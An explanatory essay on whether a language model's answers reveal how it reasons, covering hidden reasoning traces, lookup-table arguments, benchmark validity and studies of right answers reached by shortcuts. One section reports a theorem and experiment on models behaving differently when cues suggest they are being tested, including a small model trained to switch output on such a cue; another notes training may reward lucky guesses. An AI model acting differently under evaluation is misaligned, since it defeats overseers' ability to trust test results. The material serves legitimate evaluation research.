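# Judging how well a language model thinks from its answers alone

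## What does it mean to judge a model's thinking by its answers?

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text and then produce text. People judge how good they are mostly by giving them a set of questions, marking the answers and reporting a score. They often conclude from the score that the model can reason, or that it only appears to. They are then using the score as a proxy for the quality of the model's thinking, which they cannot measure directly. How good a proxy it is depends a good deal on what "thinking well" means.

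*Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, includes an example in which Claude is asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. Claude correctly answers 21. By default, Anthropic's newer models return the answer with an empty field where a text of the model's thinking could have appeared, so the evaluator has very little to go on besides the correct answer.

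Claude could have found that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21 in several ways, and the answer alone doesn't show which it used. It may have run the Euclidean algorithm. Dividing 1071 by 462 leaves 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and dividing 147 by 21 leaves 0, so the last nonzero remainder, 21, is the answer. It may have factored both numbers (3 × 3 × 7 × 17 and 2 × 3 × 7 × 11) and multiplied the shared primes. It may have remembered the answer, because Wikipedia's article on the Euclidean algorithm uses this pair as its worked example. The software around the model may also have passed the problem to a calculator.

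### Answer, written solution, trace and computation

The *final answer* is the part the evaluator scores, here the number 21. The *written solution* is the argument the model presents with that answer. One of Anthropic's sample replies includes a written solution that begins by naming the Euclidean algorithm, while another gives only a sentence with the number. The *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is text the model generates before its reply. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to write such traces because the traces improve results on hard problems. The *internal computation* is the arithmetic that generates all of this text. It uses the model's weights (numbers fixed by training) to compute activations (numbers produced while the model runs), and from these it produces each word of the trace and the reply.

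The reasoning trace is another output, though it reads like someone thinking and is easy to mistake for the computation. How closely it reflects the process that produced the answer is a disputed empirical question.

Who can see what depends on the model and on the evaluator's position:

| | User of a closed model | User of an open-weight model | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | yes | yes | yes |
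| Written solution, if there is one | yes | yes | yes |
| Reasoning trace | a summary, or nothing | yes | yes |
| Internal computation | no | yes | yes |

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights and enough code to run it. An evaluator with *black-box access* can only send inputs and read outputs, while one with *internal access* can inspect weights or activations. Some outside evaluators have agreements with developers that give them a level of access between the two.

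These levels limit what a study can claim. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that a closed model is good enough for an existence proof, which shows that some system can do a task at all. Measuring how well the model does the task is harder, because the provider can change the model without changing its name. They cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. A closed product may also contain web search, hidden instructions or other tools, so the language model may not deserve the credit for an answer. They conclude that closed models are not suitable for studying mechanisms.

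*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), sorts the evidence in a similar way. Behavioural evidence comes from scoring answers, representational evidence from finding out what information the activations encode, and mechanistic evidence from changing that information to see whether the answer changes. Behavioural tests work on any system, but they are the weakest of the three for claims about cognition, because memorised test items or surface cues can produce the same answer as the ability being tested.

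### Why the trace is usually missing

OpenAI made the original decision to hide a model's reasoning trace when it released o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) argues that the trace could one day let OpenAI monitor a model for signs of, say, manipulating the user. This requires the model to be free to write its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train the trace to comply with its policies, and it did not want to show customers a trace without such training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. To partly make up for hiding the trace, OpenAI trained the model to repeat useful ideas from it in the answer. A solution written by o1 is therefore partly a trained substitute for the trace, which matters when someone offers it as a record of how the model reached its answer.

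OpenAI still withholds its models' raw reasoning, and other companies now do the same. According to OpenAI's current guide for developers, *Reasoning models*, developers can get a summary on request and a count of the reasoning tokens (the word-sized pieces of text in the trace), but not the tokens themselves. Google returns only summaries of what it calls its Gemini models' raw thoughts, though it bills for the full text. According to the AWS documentation page *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. Today no Anthropic setting returns the raw text, and newer models omit even the summary unless the developer asks for it. Anthropic says this is to prevent misuse. Several of these models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the reply.

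OpenAI exposes the raw trace of its open-weight gpt-oss models, as its guide *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains. Researchers studying models in general can therefore get traces by switching to one of these models, but that doesn't help someone who has to judge a particular closed model.

Summaries are a poor replacement for the full reasoning trace. Anthropic uses a different model from the one under test to write its summaries, and a summary that shows three lines of division could come from a trace that began by recalling 21 and then checked it. Companies may release only a summary even for a prominent result. When an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in May 2026, a researcher at the company said that OpenAI had released the chain of thought. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* points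 out that OpenAI had instead released a "rewritten summary" that two human experts produced with the help of another OpenAI model.

Developers are also losing access to token probabilities, which would show how strongly a model favoured 21 over another number. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove requests for these probabilities whenever reasoning is on, and reasoning cannot be turned off on GPT-6 Astra.

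### Three things "thinking well" can mean

If the evaluator says that Claude thinks well about divisors, this could be a claim about *soundness*, meaning that the steps Claude gives justify its answer. Soundness is a property of the argument, and anyone can check it by reading the argument, regardless of who or what wrote it. The three divisions above are sound even if the model copied them.

A judgement about a model's thinking could instead be a claim about *process*, the kind of computation that caused the answer. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, give the example of addition. A model that has learned a general algorithm is competent at addition, even if no human adds that way, but a model that looks up memorised sums in a table is not, because the table is useless for any sum it does not contain.

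The evaluator may instead mean *reliability*, a tendency to be right on new cases, such as finding that the greatest common divisor of 2346 and 897 is 69. A pocket calculator is very reliable but gives no argument for its answers, and a student who copies out a sound proof may still get the next question wrong.

A single score supports some of these claims much more strongly than others. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each asking for the greatest common divisor of two numbers picked at random below 10,000, and gets 90 right.

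This is decent evidence of reliability. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, so the model's true rate on random pairs from that range probably lies within about 6 points of 90%. This estimate depends on random sampling, so it applies only to the range sampled. Extending it to longer numbers, or to the same problem posed as a story about cutting ribbon, requires a further assumption.

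For process, the score matters only so far as rival processes would have scored differently. In the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance of this score under process A) ÷ (chance of this score under process B)

There are about 50 million such pairs, so a memorised table would probably have scored badly, and the score of 90 is strong evidence against one. The score hardly helps us tell Euclid's method from factoring. More seriously, it is also what we would expect from a shortcut that finds every common factor of 2 and 3 but ignores all other primes. A prime p divides both of two random numbers with probability 1/p², and multiplying (1 − 1/p²) over all the primes from 5 upwards gives about 0.91, so the shortcut would be right on about 91% of random pairs. (Always answering "1" would be right on 61%.) Yet for 1071 and 462 the shortcut gives 3, when the correct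 answer is 21.

The shortcut also shows why someone who cares about reliability might come to care about process. It will keep scoring 91% on fresh random pairs, but it will score zero on pairs that share a factor of 5, 7 or any larger prime. The evaluator could not have learned this from the original result.

An evaluator can learn very little about the soundness of a model's reasoning from its score, because nobody has read the argument. Valid steps from true premises cannot end in a false conclusion, so if the answer key is correct, a wrong answer means that something went wrong between the question and the scored reply. But a model can reach a right answer through unsound reasoning, so an evaluator who wants to judge soundness has to read the written solution.

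Researchers disagree about how much process matters in practice. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to talk about what models can do than to discount it because of how they do it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute wants "the right answer for the right reason", so that people can trust a system in areas where they can't check its results. These positions are less opposed than they sound, because process matters little when someone can verify every answer, and Mitchell is concerned with people who can't.

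### Construct validity, competence and performance

Psychologists have argued for seventy years about when a test score justifies a claim about a mind. Their term for the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure is *construct validity*. Without it, *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. For that study, 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found recurring weaknesses in how benchmark makers defined the property, chose the tasks and scored the results. Researchers also disagree about what establishes validity, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts. On Denny Borsboom's causal account, the property must really exist in the test-taker, and differences in it must cause the differences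 in scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask only whether the evidence warrants the particular conclusions people draw from a score. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl define a property by its place in a network of relations, so a reasoning test is valid if its scores rise and fall with other measures as the theory predicts. Freiesleben favours this last account for language models because interpretability research has so far isolated mechanisms mainly for narrow behaviours, not for anything as broad as reasoning. On that account, an evaluator could support a claim about reasoning with many well-chosen scores, without looking inside the model. Borsboom's account also requires some argument about what causes the scores. On either account, the answers to a hundred divisor problems are evidence about one narrow task.

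The distinction between *competence* and *performance* goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf restate it without presupposing a humanlike mind. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and one who knows the material can still panic and perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models nearly always use the distinction to explain away successes, and seldom ask whether a failure hides an ability. Their complaint seems logically fair, because wrong answers are no more conclusive about competence than right ones, at least until someone has ruled out causes such as a confusing format or too little room to work.

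### The four combinations

Crossing the quality of the reasoning with the correctness of the answer gives four cases, here for 1071 and 462:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | Euclid's three divisions, ending in 21 | The same three divisions, then a slip that puts "12" in the reply |
| **Unsound reasoning** | "462 is 21 × 22, so the answer is 21", with no look at 1071 | "Both divide by 3, so the answer is 3" |

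A score for final answers separates right answers from wrong ones, but when "thinking" means soundness of reasoning, claims about it depend on whether the reasoning behind those answers is sound. The difference would not matter much if nearly all replies had either sound reasoning and a right answer or unsound reasoning and a wrong answer.

Models can give correct answers even when their reasoning is faulty. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...* (2025) describes models that commit to "true" or "false" first and then write faulty reasoning, and others that miscalculate slightly but still pick the correct option because it is the closest to their result. In *SEABED* (2026), a Southeast Asian benchmark for reasoning about audio, an audit of reasoning traces classed 15.1% of correct answers as lucky guesses. The figure was 65.8% for identifying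 dialects and languages.

Examples for the top-right cell are harder to find, partly because, as already noted, sound steps in a strictly deductive problem lead to a wrong score only through a slip at the end, a misread question or a marking error. In *SEABED*, 9.7% of wrong answers cited the right content from the recording. These belong in the bottom row because the model identified the relevant content but then drew the wrong conclusion from it, which is a failure of reasoning.

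## Can answers alone ever show how a model thinks?

The divisor shortcut scores 91% on random pairs, but a test with more multiples of 5 and 7 would expose it. Better tests would solve many problems with scores in the same way. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block asked whether even a test covering every possible question would be enough.

### Block's lookup table

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that people stop asking whether machines can think and ask instead whether a machine could pass for a person in typed conversation. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block first makes this test more demanding. Because judges are easy to fool and a machine might pass once by luck, he requires the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then describes a machine that has this capacity but, he says, does not think.

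The number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, because English has a finite number of words and a person can type only so many in an hour. With enough time and money, a large team of programmers could record every conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To keep the personality consistent, they might use the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on for the hour.

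This machine could answer any question convincingly, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing behind it, a view he calls *psychologism*. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched a similar machine in 1956, as the computer scientist Stuart Shieber notes in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). They wrote that a machine with a suitable dictionary of responses would satisfy Turing's definition but "does not reflect our usual intuitive concept of thinking".

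Block claims only that at least one way of producing good answers doesn't count as intelligence. He says that if we met Martians who behaved like us but whose minds worked quite differently, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He calls the machine unintelligent because looking things up is such elementary processing, and he would still do so if the same table had come together by cosmic accident instead of from people's replies. So on his account, the fact that a language model learned from human writing would not be enough to show that it doesn't think.

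This argument is about process, in the sense used earlier. The table is perfectly reliable for an hour. It can even give sound reasoning, since a programmer could have recorded Euclid's three divisions for 1071 and 462 along with the answer.

Some philosophers reject Block's argument outright. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a 2005 reply, Hanoch Ben-Yami argues that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour matters, not the nature of its processes. More often, critics accept that the machine is conceivable but point out how big it would have to be.

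### The reply from size

Block anticipated this objection. He quotes a rough estimate that an hour's conversation would require about 10^1500 strings of sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, which one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute.

Someone evaluating a language model, however, wants to know how a system running on real hardware produced its answers, so they can rule out any system that could not exist. Shieber grants that Block is right in principle, but uses this point to argue that a short conversation can rule out a lookup table with a negligible chance of error.

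Shieber's argument starts with sampling. If you throw darts at random at a board and 75% land in the red region, then probably about 75% of the board is red, and you can be more confident of this the more darts you throw. In the same way, a judge who picks questions at random learns how the system would do on all the questions that could have come up. Suppose a system can answer at most half of all possible questions. Shieber shows that its chance of getting more than 75% right on k random ones is below e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

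Shieber then considers how much storage the table would need. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so each extra character about doubles the number of possible conversations and the size of the table. He makes a deliberately generous estimate that the universe could store 10^200 bits. The table would exceed that limit at about 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of talk. A system that does well on random conversations of that length therefore cannot be looking each one up in a table.

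Arithmetic makes the point more cleanly, because there the set of possible questions is exact. There are 9 × 10^19 numbers with 20 digits, so there are about 8 × 10^39 ordered pairs of them. A table of their products needs that many entries, or half as many if it treats a × b and b × a as one. Each product has 39 or 40 digits and takes up about 133 bits. Imagine a model with ten trillion weights of 16 bits each, all of them devoted to storing products. It would have room for about 1.2 × 10^12, which covers fewer than one in 10^27 of the questions. If an evaluator picks two 20-digit numbers at random and the model multiplies them correctly, even once, it almost certainly did not recall the product. (A smaller file that could still reproduce every product would have to compute them, so it would be a procedure for multiplying and not a table.)

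The conclusion depends on the size of the range and on choosing the questions at random. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and any model could memorise their products. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque thought that a table of the sums of all pairs of 10-digit numbers, with 10^20 entries, was around the limit of what anyone could build. A table for adding twenty 10-digit numbers would need 10^200 entries, and a partial table holding 10^20 of them would almost never contain a randomly chosen question.

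Most test questions for language models are not random draws from a large, well-defined set. Nobody can list all possible questions about contract law and pick from them at random, and a question taken from a textbook may be in the training data along with its answer. For such questions, the argument from size does little to rule out memorized answers. Shieber adds that a published transcript is weaker evidence for its readers than for the person who asked the questions, because readers can't tell whether the questions were random. He compares such a transcript to a "cooked demo", in which the presenter asks only what the machine can handle.

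Even with random questions, the argument from size rules out only stored answers, not small tricks. The divisor shortcut takes a few lines of code, and Block describes a 200-line program by Joseph Weizenbaum that fooled people by picking out key words such as "father" and printing stock replies. Block suggests that a modest table combined with a collection of such tricks might converse as well as most people.

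A system can also pass a test by relaying answers it didn't work out. In Block's example, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant, but he is only copying each one's moves to the other board. Shieber gives a six-line program that would pass two simultaneous Turing tests in the same way, by sending each judge's messages to the other. A model that sends a multiplication to a calculator is also relaying.

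### Is a compact procedure enough for thinking?

Levesque thinks that, at least for addition, answers are enough to show that a system is adding once the evaluator has ruled out storage, tricks and relays. He imagines a person who cannot add but follows a short book of instructions: look up the sum of two single digits in a 10 × 10 table, carry, move one column to the left. He argues that someone who memorises this book has learned to add, whether or not they realise it. He counts versions of the book that handle two or ten digits at a time as unusual ways of adding. When a table would be too big to exist, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together, and he would call any general procedure of that kind addition.

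Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, formalises a similar idea. A system memorises if its description gets longer as it covers more cases, and it knows a subject if a description of fixed length covers an unlimited number of them. Choi accepts that, by this criterion, a circuit built to add 64-bit numbers does not know addition, because adding longer numbers would take more circuitry, whereas a short general program does know it. The two give identical answers on every pair of 64-bit numbers, so even if this definition is right, no test within that range could show which kind of system an evaluator is testing.

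Others doubt that compactness can settle whether a program thinks. Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), finds it extremely interesting that a small program might think where a giant table with the same behaviour would not, but he is reluctant to take a position. Block responds that anyone who adds "and it must not use an enormous table" to the definition of intelligence has conceded his point, since that is a condition on what happens inside. This seems logically right, but an evaluator can accept it, because random sampling and a limit on storage let them check the condition from outside.

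### When more tests cannot help

An evaluator usually cannot tell from answers alone which general procedure a system uses. For example, the method taught in schools for multiplying 47 by 86 multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other: 4 × 8 = 32, 4 × 6 = 24, 7 × 8 = 56 and 7 × 6 = 42. It then adds 3,200, 240, 560 and 42 to get 4,042. A method that Karatsuba and Ofman published in 1962 needs only three multiplications: 4 × 8 = 32, 7 × 6 = 42 and (4 + 7) × (8 + 6) = 154. Subtracting 32 and 42 from 154 leaves 80, which is the sum of 24 and 56, and 3,200 + 800 + 42 is 4,042. Karatsuba's method is far faster on long numbers, but both methods always give the correct product, so no number of correct answers would be evidence for one over the other.

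Two systems are *observationally equivalent* on a set of tests if they give the same outputs on all of them or, for systems that answer partly at random, the same outputs with the same probabilities. If processes A and B are equivalent in this way, any result on those tests is equally likely under both. The ratio of those probabilities in Bayes' rule is then 1, so the result doesn't change the odds between A and B, and neither does asking more questions of the same kind.

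It matters a great deal whether two systems give the same answers to every possible question or only to those in the test. Suppose an evaluator takes divisor problems from a textbook chapter in which the numbers never share a prime factor other than 2 or 3. Euclid's method and the shortcut both score 100%, and ten thousand more problems from that chapter would not distinguish them. The single pair 1071 and 462 would. The systems differ in reliability as well as process, but the evaluator's questions don't reveal it. One way to find better questions is to make controlled changes to existing ones, and working out how many changes are needed is a separate mathematical problem.

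Karatsuba's method and the school method of multiplication give the same products, so correct answers alone can't show which one a system uses. An evaluator would need other evidence, such as running times, the pattern of occasional slips or access to the internals. But two systems that agree on every possible question are equally reliable, so anyone who cares only about getting right answers doesn't need to know which one they have.

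### The 2026 non-identifiability result

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the problem as a theorem about alignment, meaning whether a model follows the intended norms in all situations and not just under test. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees the model's behaviour only on a limited set of interactions.
- The model's behaviour may depend on cues that correlate with being tested, such as the style of the prompt.
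- At least two of the possible accounts of the model agree on everything in the test and disagree somewhere outside it.

If two accounts of how a model thinks assign the same probabilities to its replies, no test based only on transcripts can tell them apart. The probability of a transcript is the probability of the evaluator's messages multiplied by the probability of the model's replies. The two accounts therefore assign the same probability to every transcript and to any score computed from the transcripts, so no rule for deciding between them can do better than chance.

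The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro says that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result, and that finite testing still provides useful evidence about behaviour within the range tested. The theorem is useful because it shows which assumptions someone must deny to claim more than that. Although he writes about alignment, the proof doesn't depend on it, so the result applies equally to rival accounts of how a model reasons.

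He illustrates it with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. In the tests, guardrails always lined the bridge. A careful agent failed in 0.009% of 100,000 test runs, and an agent programmed to take risky shortcuts when guardrails were scarce failed in 0.008%. When guardrails appeared only half the time, the careful agent's failure rate was 0.024% and the risky agent's was 48.381%.

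He also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to print one label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and a different label when told it was in real use. It did so every time on new prompts. When he reworded these statements, it printed the intended label in only 15.9% of cases and no valid label in two-thirds. This shows that ordinary training can produce a model that switches its output on a cue. Because he built the switch in deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often models acquire one by themselves.

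The theorem is compatible with Shieber's claim that a sample can reveal a general capacity, because Shieber's judge samples from the whole range of questions, while Santos-Grueiro's evaluator is confined to one part of it. If two systems differ on 1% of the cases that come up in practice, 300 randomly chosen cases have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of missing every difference. Random sampling from real use is therefore a good way to detect common differences. It is much less effective for rare ones, and it can't detect differences in kinds of cases that have not yet come up.

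A model that recognises a test could still defeat the sampling. Santos-Grueiro proves that the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in use is at most √(2I), where I measures how much the cues available to the model reveal about whether it is being tested. If they reveal nothing, the gap is zero. An evaluator can therefore limit the gap without examining the model's internals, by making tests hard to distinguish from real use. He argues that settling the matter would take information beyond inputs and outputs, though researchers dispute how much outside auditors need it.

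### Does the mechanism matter?

Even if answers leave the mechanism open, that may not matter for some uses of a model. Bubeck prefers to talk about what models can do because of what he wants them for. He told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI is trying to build models that solve problems that matter and speed up research. For that purpose, reliability matters most, along with soundness when the output is a proof. Mathematicians can check the proof for the unit distance problem line by line, and it would be just as valid if the model had found it by some crude method. Intuitions about which mechanisms are good enough have also often been wrong. Quanta recalls that in the 1990s people found it hard to imagine that brute-force search could beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov.

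Mitchell accepts much of this. Her example is AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures. It seems to work, though it relies on complicated statistical associations that nobody understands. She demands that a model be right for the right reasons when people can't check its answers, and she cares about its process mainly as a guide to reliability. If we knew that a model ran Euclid's method, we would expect it to handle numbers with a common factor of 7 even if we had never tested it on any.

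Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, takes a position between them. He wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, and he doesn't mind whether anyone calls that reasoning.

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks reasoning models mostly do not learn the algorithms. His working hypothesis is that they do something between pattern matching and reasoning, which he calls "approximate retrieval", and that they fail when a problem needs more steps than their training prepared them for. Bubeck dismisses an Apple study that reported such failures, saying they came from a training quirk in now-obsolete models. Kambhampati agrees that newer models get further, and says training on more examples has raised the limit. So the improvement fits both accounts, at least until someone finds a kind of problem on which they predict different results.

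Someone who acts on a model's advice without checking it can't wait for researchers to settle whether answers alone can show how a model thinks. They need some reason to think their case resembles the ones the model did well on. Testing the model on a random sample of similar cases can provide that reason, even if nobody knows how the model reaches its answers. But if their case is of a new kind, they have to assume something about how the model works that the test didn't check.

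## How often does a right answer rest on bad reasoning?

Evaluators read the solutions behind right answers far less often than they mark final answers, because reading solutions is slow and hard problems need specialists.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, collected solutions by two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems. The models got 117 of the final answers right, or 80.1%. Graduate students with long experience of mathematics competitions then checked the solutions and found sound reasoning behind only 58 of the 117. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models answered 13 of 31 correctly, and none of the 13 had a sound solution.

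The students rejected any solution with a step that did not follow from the problem and the steps before it, so a proof with one gap counted the same as a wild guess. Someone who wants a proof has to be that strict. But a guess is a much stronger reason to doubt the model's next answer than a gap it could easily have filled. We therefore can't tell from Guo and colleagues' result how many of the right answers were lucky.

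### Shortcuts on hard science problems

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question more directly. It examines whether a model did the work the problem was meant to test or reached the answer by a shortcut, such as a guess, a half-remembered formula or a numerical search. The method may differ from the official solution, as long as experts would accept it and it establishes the answer.

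One of their chemistry problems asks for a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. The model recalled thallium sulfate, checked that it fits, and stopped. It never calculated the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so its solution doesn't rule them out. In a similar problem about a different metal, a model used the data to derive an equation that every candidate must satisfy, then tested iron and used the equation to exclude the other candidates. Both models tested candidates, but Ren and colleagues count only the thallium solution as a shortcut.

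To measure how often a right answer rests on bad reasoning, researchers had 21 specialists with PhDs label 300 solutions blind, about 100 each in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They used 180 of the labels to tune an AI judge and kept 120 to test it. The judge is a majority vote of three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its verdicts match the specialists' on about 75% of solutions. The researchers ran it on 3,528 solutions by eleven models. The problems came from olympiad-level sources and from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions.

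The judge found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to olympiad-level problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam. Part of this rise is because the two harder sets include solutions by much weaker models. The rates on the harder sets were still 16.1% and 26.3% when counting only the strongest current version of each model family.

### Derivation-adjusted accuracy

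These rates include shortcuts that led to wrong answers, which earn no credit. Interpreting a score requires the share of right answers that the judge flagged, which ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an old model that Ren and colleagues added as a deliberately weak reference. If all eleven models had answered the same number of questions, the judge would have flagged about 19% of their right answers.

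Ren and colleagues propose *derivation-adjusted accuracy*, which gives credit only for answers that are both right and free of a flagged shortcut:

derivation-adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − share of right answers flagged)

GPT-5.5 got 48.1% of the questions right, and the judge flagged 21.0% of those answers. Its adjusted score is 48.1% × 0.79 = 38.0%.

The adjustment can also change which model ranks first. GPT-5.5 has the highest ordinary accuracy of the eleven, followed by Kimi K3 with 46.9%. After the adjustment, Kimi K3 leads with 41.7%, and GPT-5.5 drops to third, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro.

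For GPT-5.5, the published percentages work out as follows per 1,000 questions:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **No shortcut flagged** | 380 | 400 |
| **Shortcut flagged** | 101 | 119 |

GPT-5.5 was right in 46% of the solutions with a flagged shortcut (101 of 220) and in 49% of the others (380 of 780). By Bayes' rule, a right answer multiplies the odds against a shortcut by only 49/46, or about 1.06. A right answer to one of these questions is therefore almost no evidence about whether GPT-5.5 took a shortcut.

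For GPT-4.1 the same calculation gives 7% and 14%, so a right answer roughly doubles the odds that the model didn't take a shortcut. A right answer is better evidence against a shortcut for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-5.5, even though GPT-4.1 takes far more of them, because its guesses are usually wrong and marking the answers filters many of them out. GPT-5.5 guesses correctly more often, so marking filters out a smaller share of its guesses.

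Ren and colleagues suspect that training encourages this. Developers commonly reward a reasoning model when its final answer matches a known one. A lucky guess then earns as much reward as a derivation, and more than an admission of failure. Testing this conjecture would take a controlled training experiment.

### Does a shortcut make an argument unsound?

The main example in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* is a problem where the task is to find six consecutive primes from their 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and reasoned that the primes must lie near it. It tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality and multiplied runs of six primes until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut because a local search replaced the number theory the problem was meant to test. They add that the model verified only that its candidate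 matches the given product.

Here, though, a match is enough to prove the answer. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one factorisation into primes, so if six primes multiply to the given number, no other six can. Similarly, a person looking for three consecutive primes that multiply to 385 might take the cube root, which is a little over 7, try 5 × 7 × 11, and be certain of the answer. So the model in the example bypasses the intended method, but its argument is sound. It arguably even passes the paper's own test, which allows candidates to be tried when the check is conclusive.

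Other examples are worse. One problem asks for the longest closed tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. The model stated a formula as "known", checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, which cannot establish it for every even number, and then substituted 1,038. In another solution, the model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number is prime, but the number equals 23² × 1867.

The breakdown by type suggests that few flagged solutions relied on conclusive searches. In mathematics, numerical search and enumeration made up about 16% of the flagged solutions, while guessed formulas and guessed answers made up 69%. Searches were even rarer in physics and chemistry. So most of the flags would remain even if every search were as conclusive as the one for six primes. These shares are rough because the first version of the judge agreed with the specialists on the type of shortcut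 less than half the time.

Derivation-adjusted accuracy can also overstate how sound a model's reasoning is. A model that attempts a proper derivation but makes a mistake has not taken a shortcut, so it still gets credit if its answer is right. When Ren and colleagues ran an automatic step checker on 117 right answers without shortcuts, it reported errors in 53% of them. Some of those reports are surely false alarms, but Guo and colleagues' human readers also rejected the reasoning in about half of the right answers they saw. On IneqMath, a benchmark of inequality problems that Ren and colleagues cite, the accuracy of top models falls substantially when graders examine every step.

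### How far to trust the judge

The AI judge missed 40 of the 103 solutions that the specialists called shortcuts (39%) and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 that they called clean (17%). Ren and colleagues point out that the misses outnumber the false alarms, and conclude that all their rates are lower bounds. This doesn't follow, because whether misses outnumber false alarms depends on how common shortcuts are.

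If p is the true rate of shortcuts, the judge will flag this share of solutions:

flagged = 0.612p + 0.168(1 − p)

Suppose 150 out of 1,000 solutions contain shortcuts. The judge catches about 92 of them and wrongly flags about 143 of the other 850, so it reports a rate of 23.5% instead of 15%. If 500 contain shortcuts, it catches 306 and wrongly flags 84, so it reports 39% instead of 50%. The two errors cancel when the true rate is p = 0.168 ÷ (1 − 0.612 + 0.168), or about 0.30. With these error rates, the reported figures are lower bounds only where the true rate exceeds about 30%.

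Solving the equation for p gives a correction for judge error:

p = (flagged − 0.168) ÷ 0.444

The rate of 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam rises to about 46%. But GPT-5.5's overall rate of 22.0% falls to about 12%, so the judge may have reported nearly twice the true rate for that model.

However, the correction makes Kimi K3's rate of 12.3% and the 2.2% rate on easy problems negative, which is impossible, so the judge cannot be raising false alarms on 17% of clean solutions everywhere. Part of the reason is probably how Ren and colleagues chose the 300 solutions. They deliberately included many that an early version of the judge had flagged, so the sample overrepresents both clean solutions that look suspicious and shortcuts that are easy to spot. In ordinary use, the judge should therefore raise fewer false alarms and miss more shortcuts, and both of these push the break-even point below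 30%.

An appendix to the paper describes a correction that copes better with this kind of sample. It uses the share of flagged solutions that really were shortcuts, and the share of unflagged solutions that were shortcuts too:

p = (true share among flagged) × flagged + (true share among unflagged) × (1 − flagged)

In physics, the early judge flagged about 13% of the solutions by the three strongest models at the time. The specialists confirmed 53.6% of its flags, and they found shortcuts in 16.7% of the solutions it had passed. The corrected rate is 0.536 × 0.13 + 0.167 × 0.87, or about 22%. Ren and colleagues apply the formula separately to each model and subject. They report that the rate rises from 31% to about 37% in mathematics and from 21% to about 38% in chemistry. (Using one set of error rates for each whole subject gives about 33% for both, which is less dramatic but points the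 same way.)

So the reported rates are probably too low on average, but we can't tell whether any particular model's rate is. The correction relies on one specialist's opinion of each solution, and in chemistry the early judge agreed with the specialists barely more often than chance. The correction also pools right and wrong answers, and the judge may make different mistakes on the right ones.

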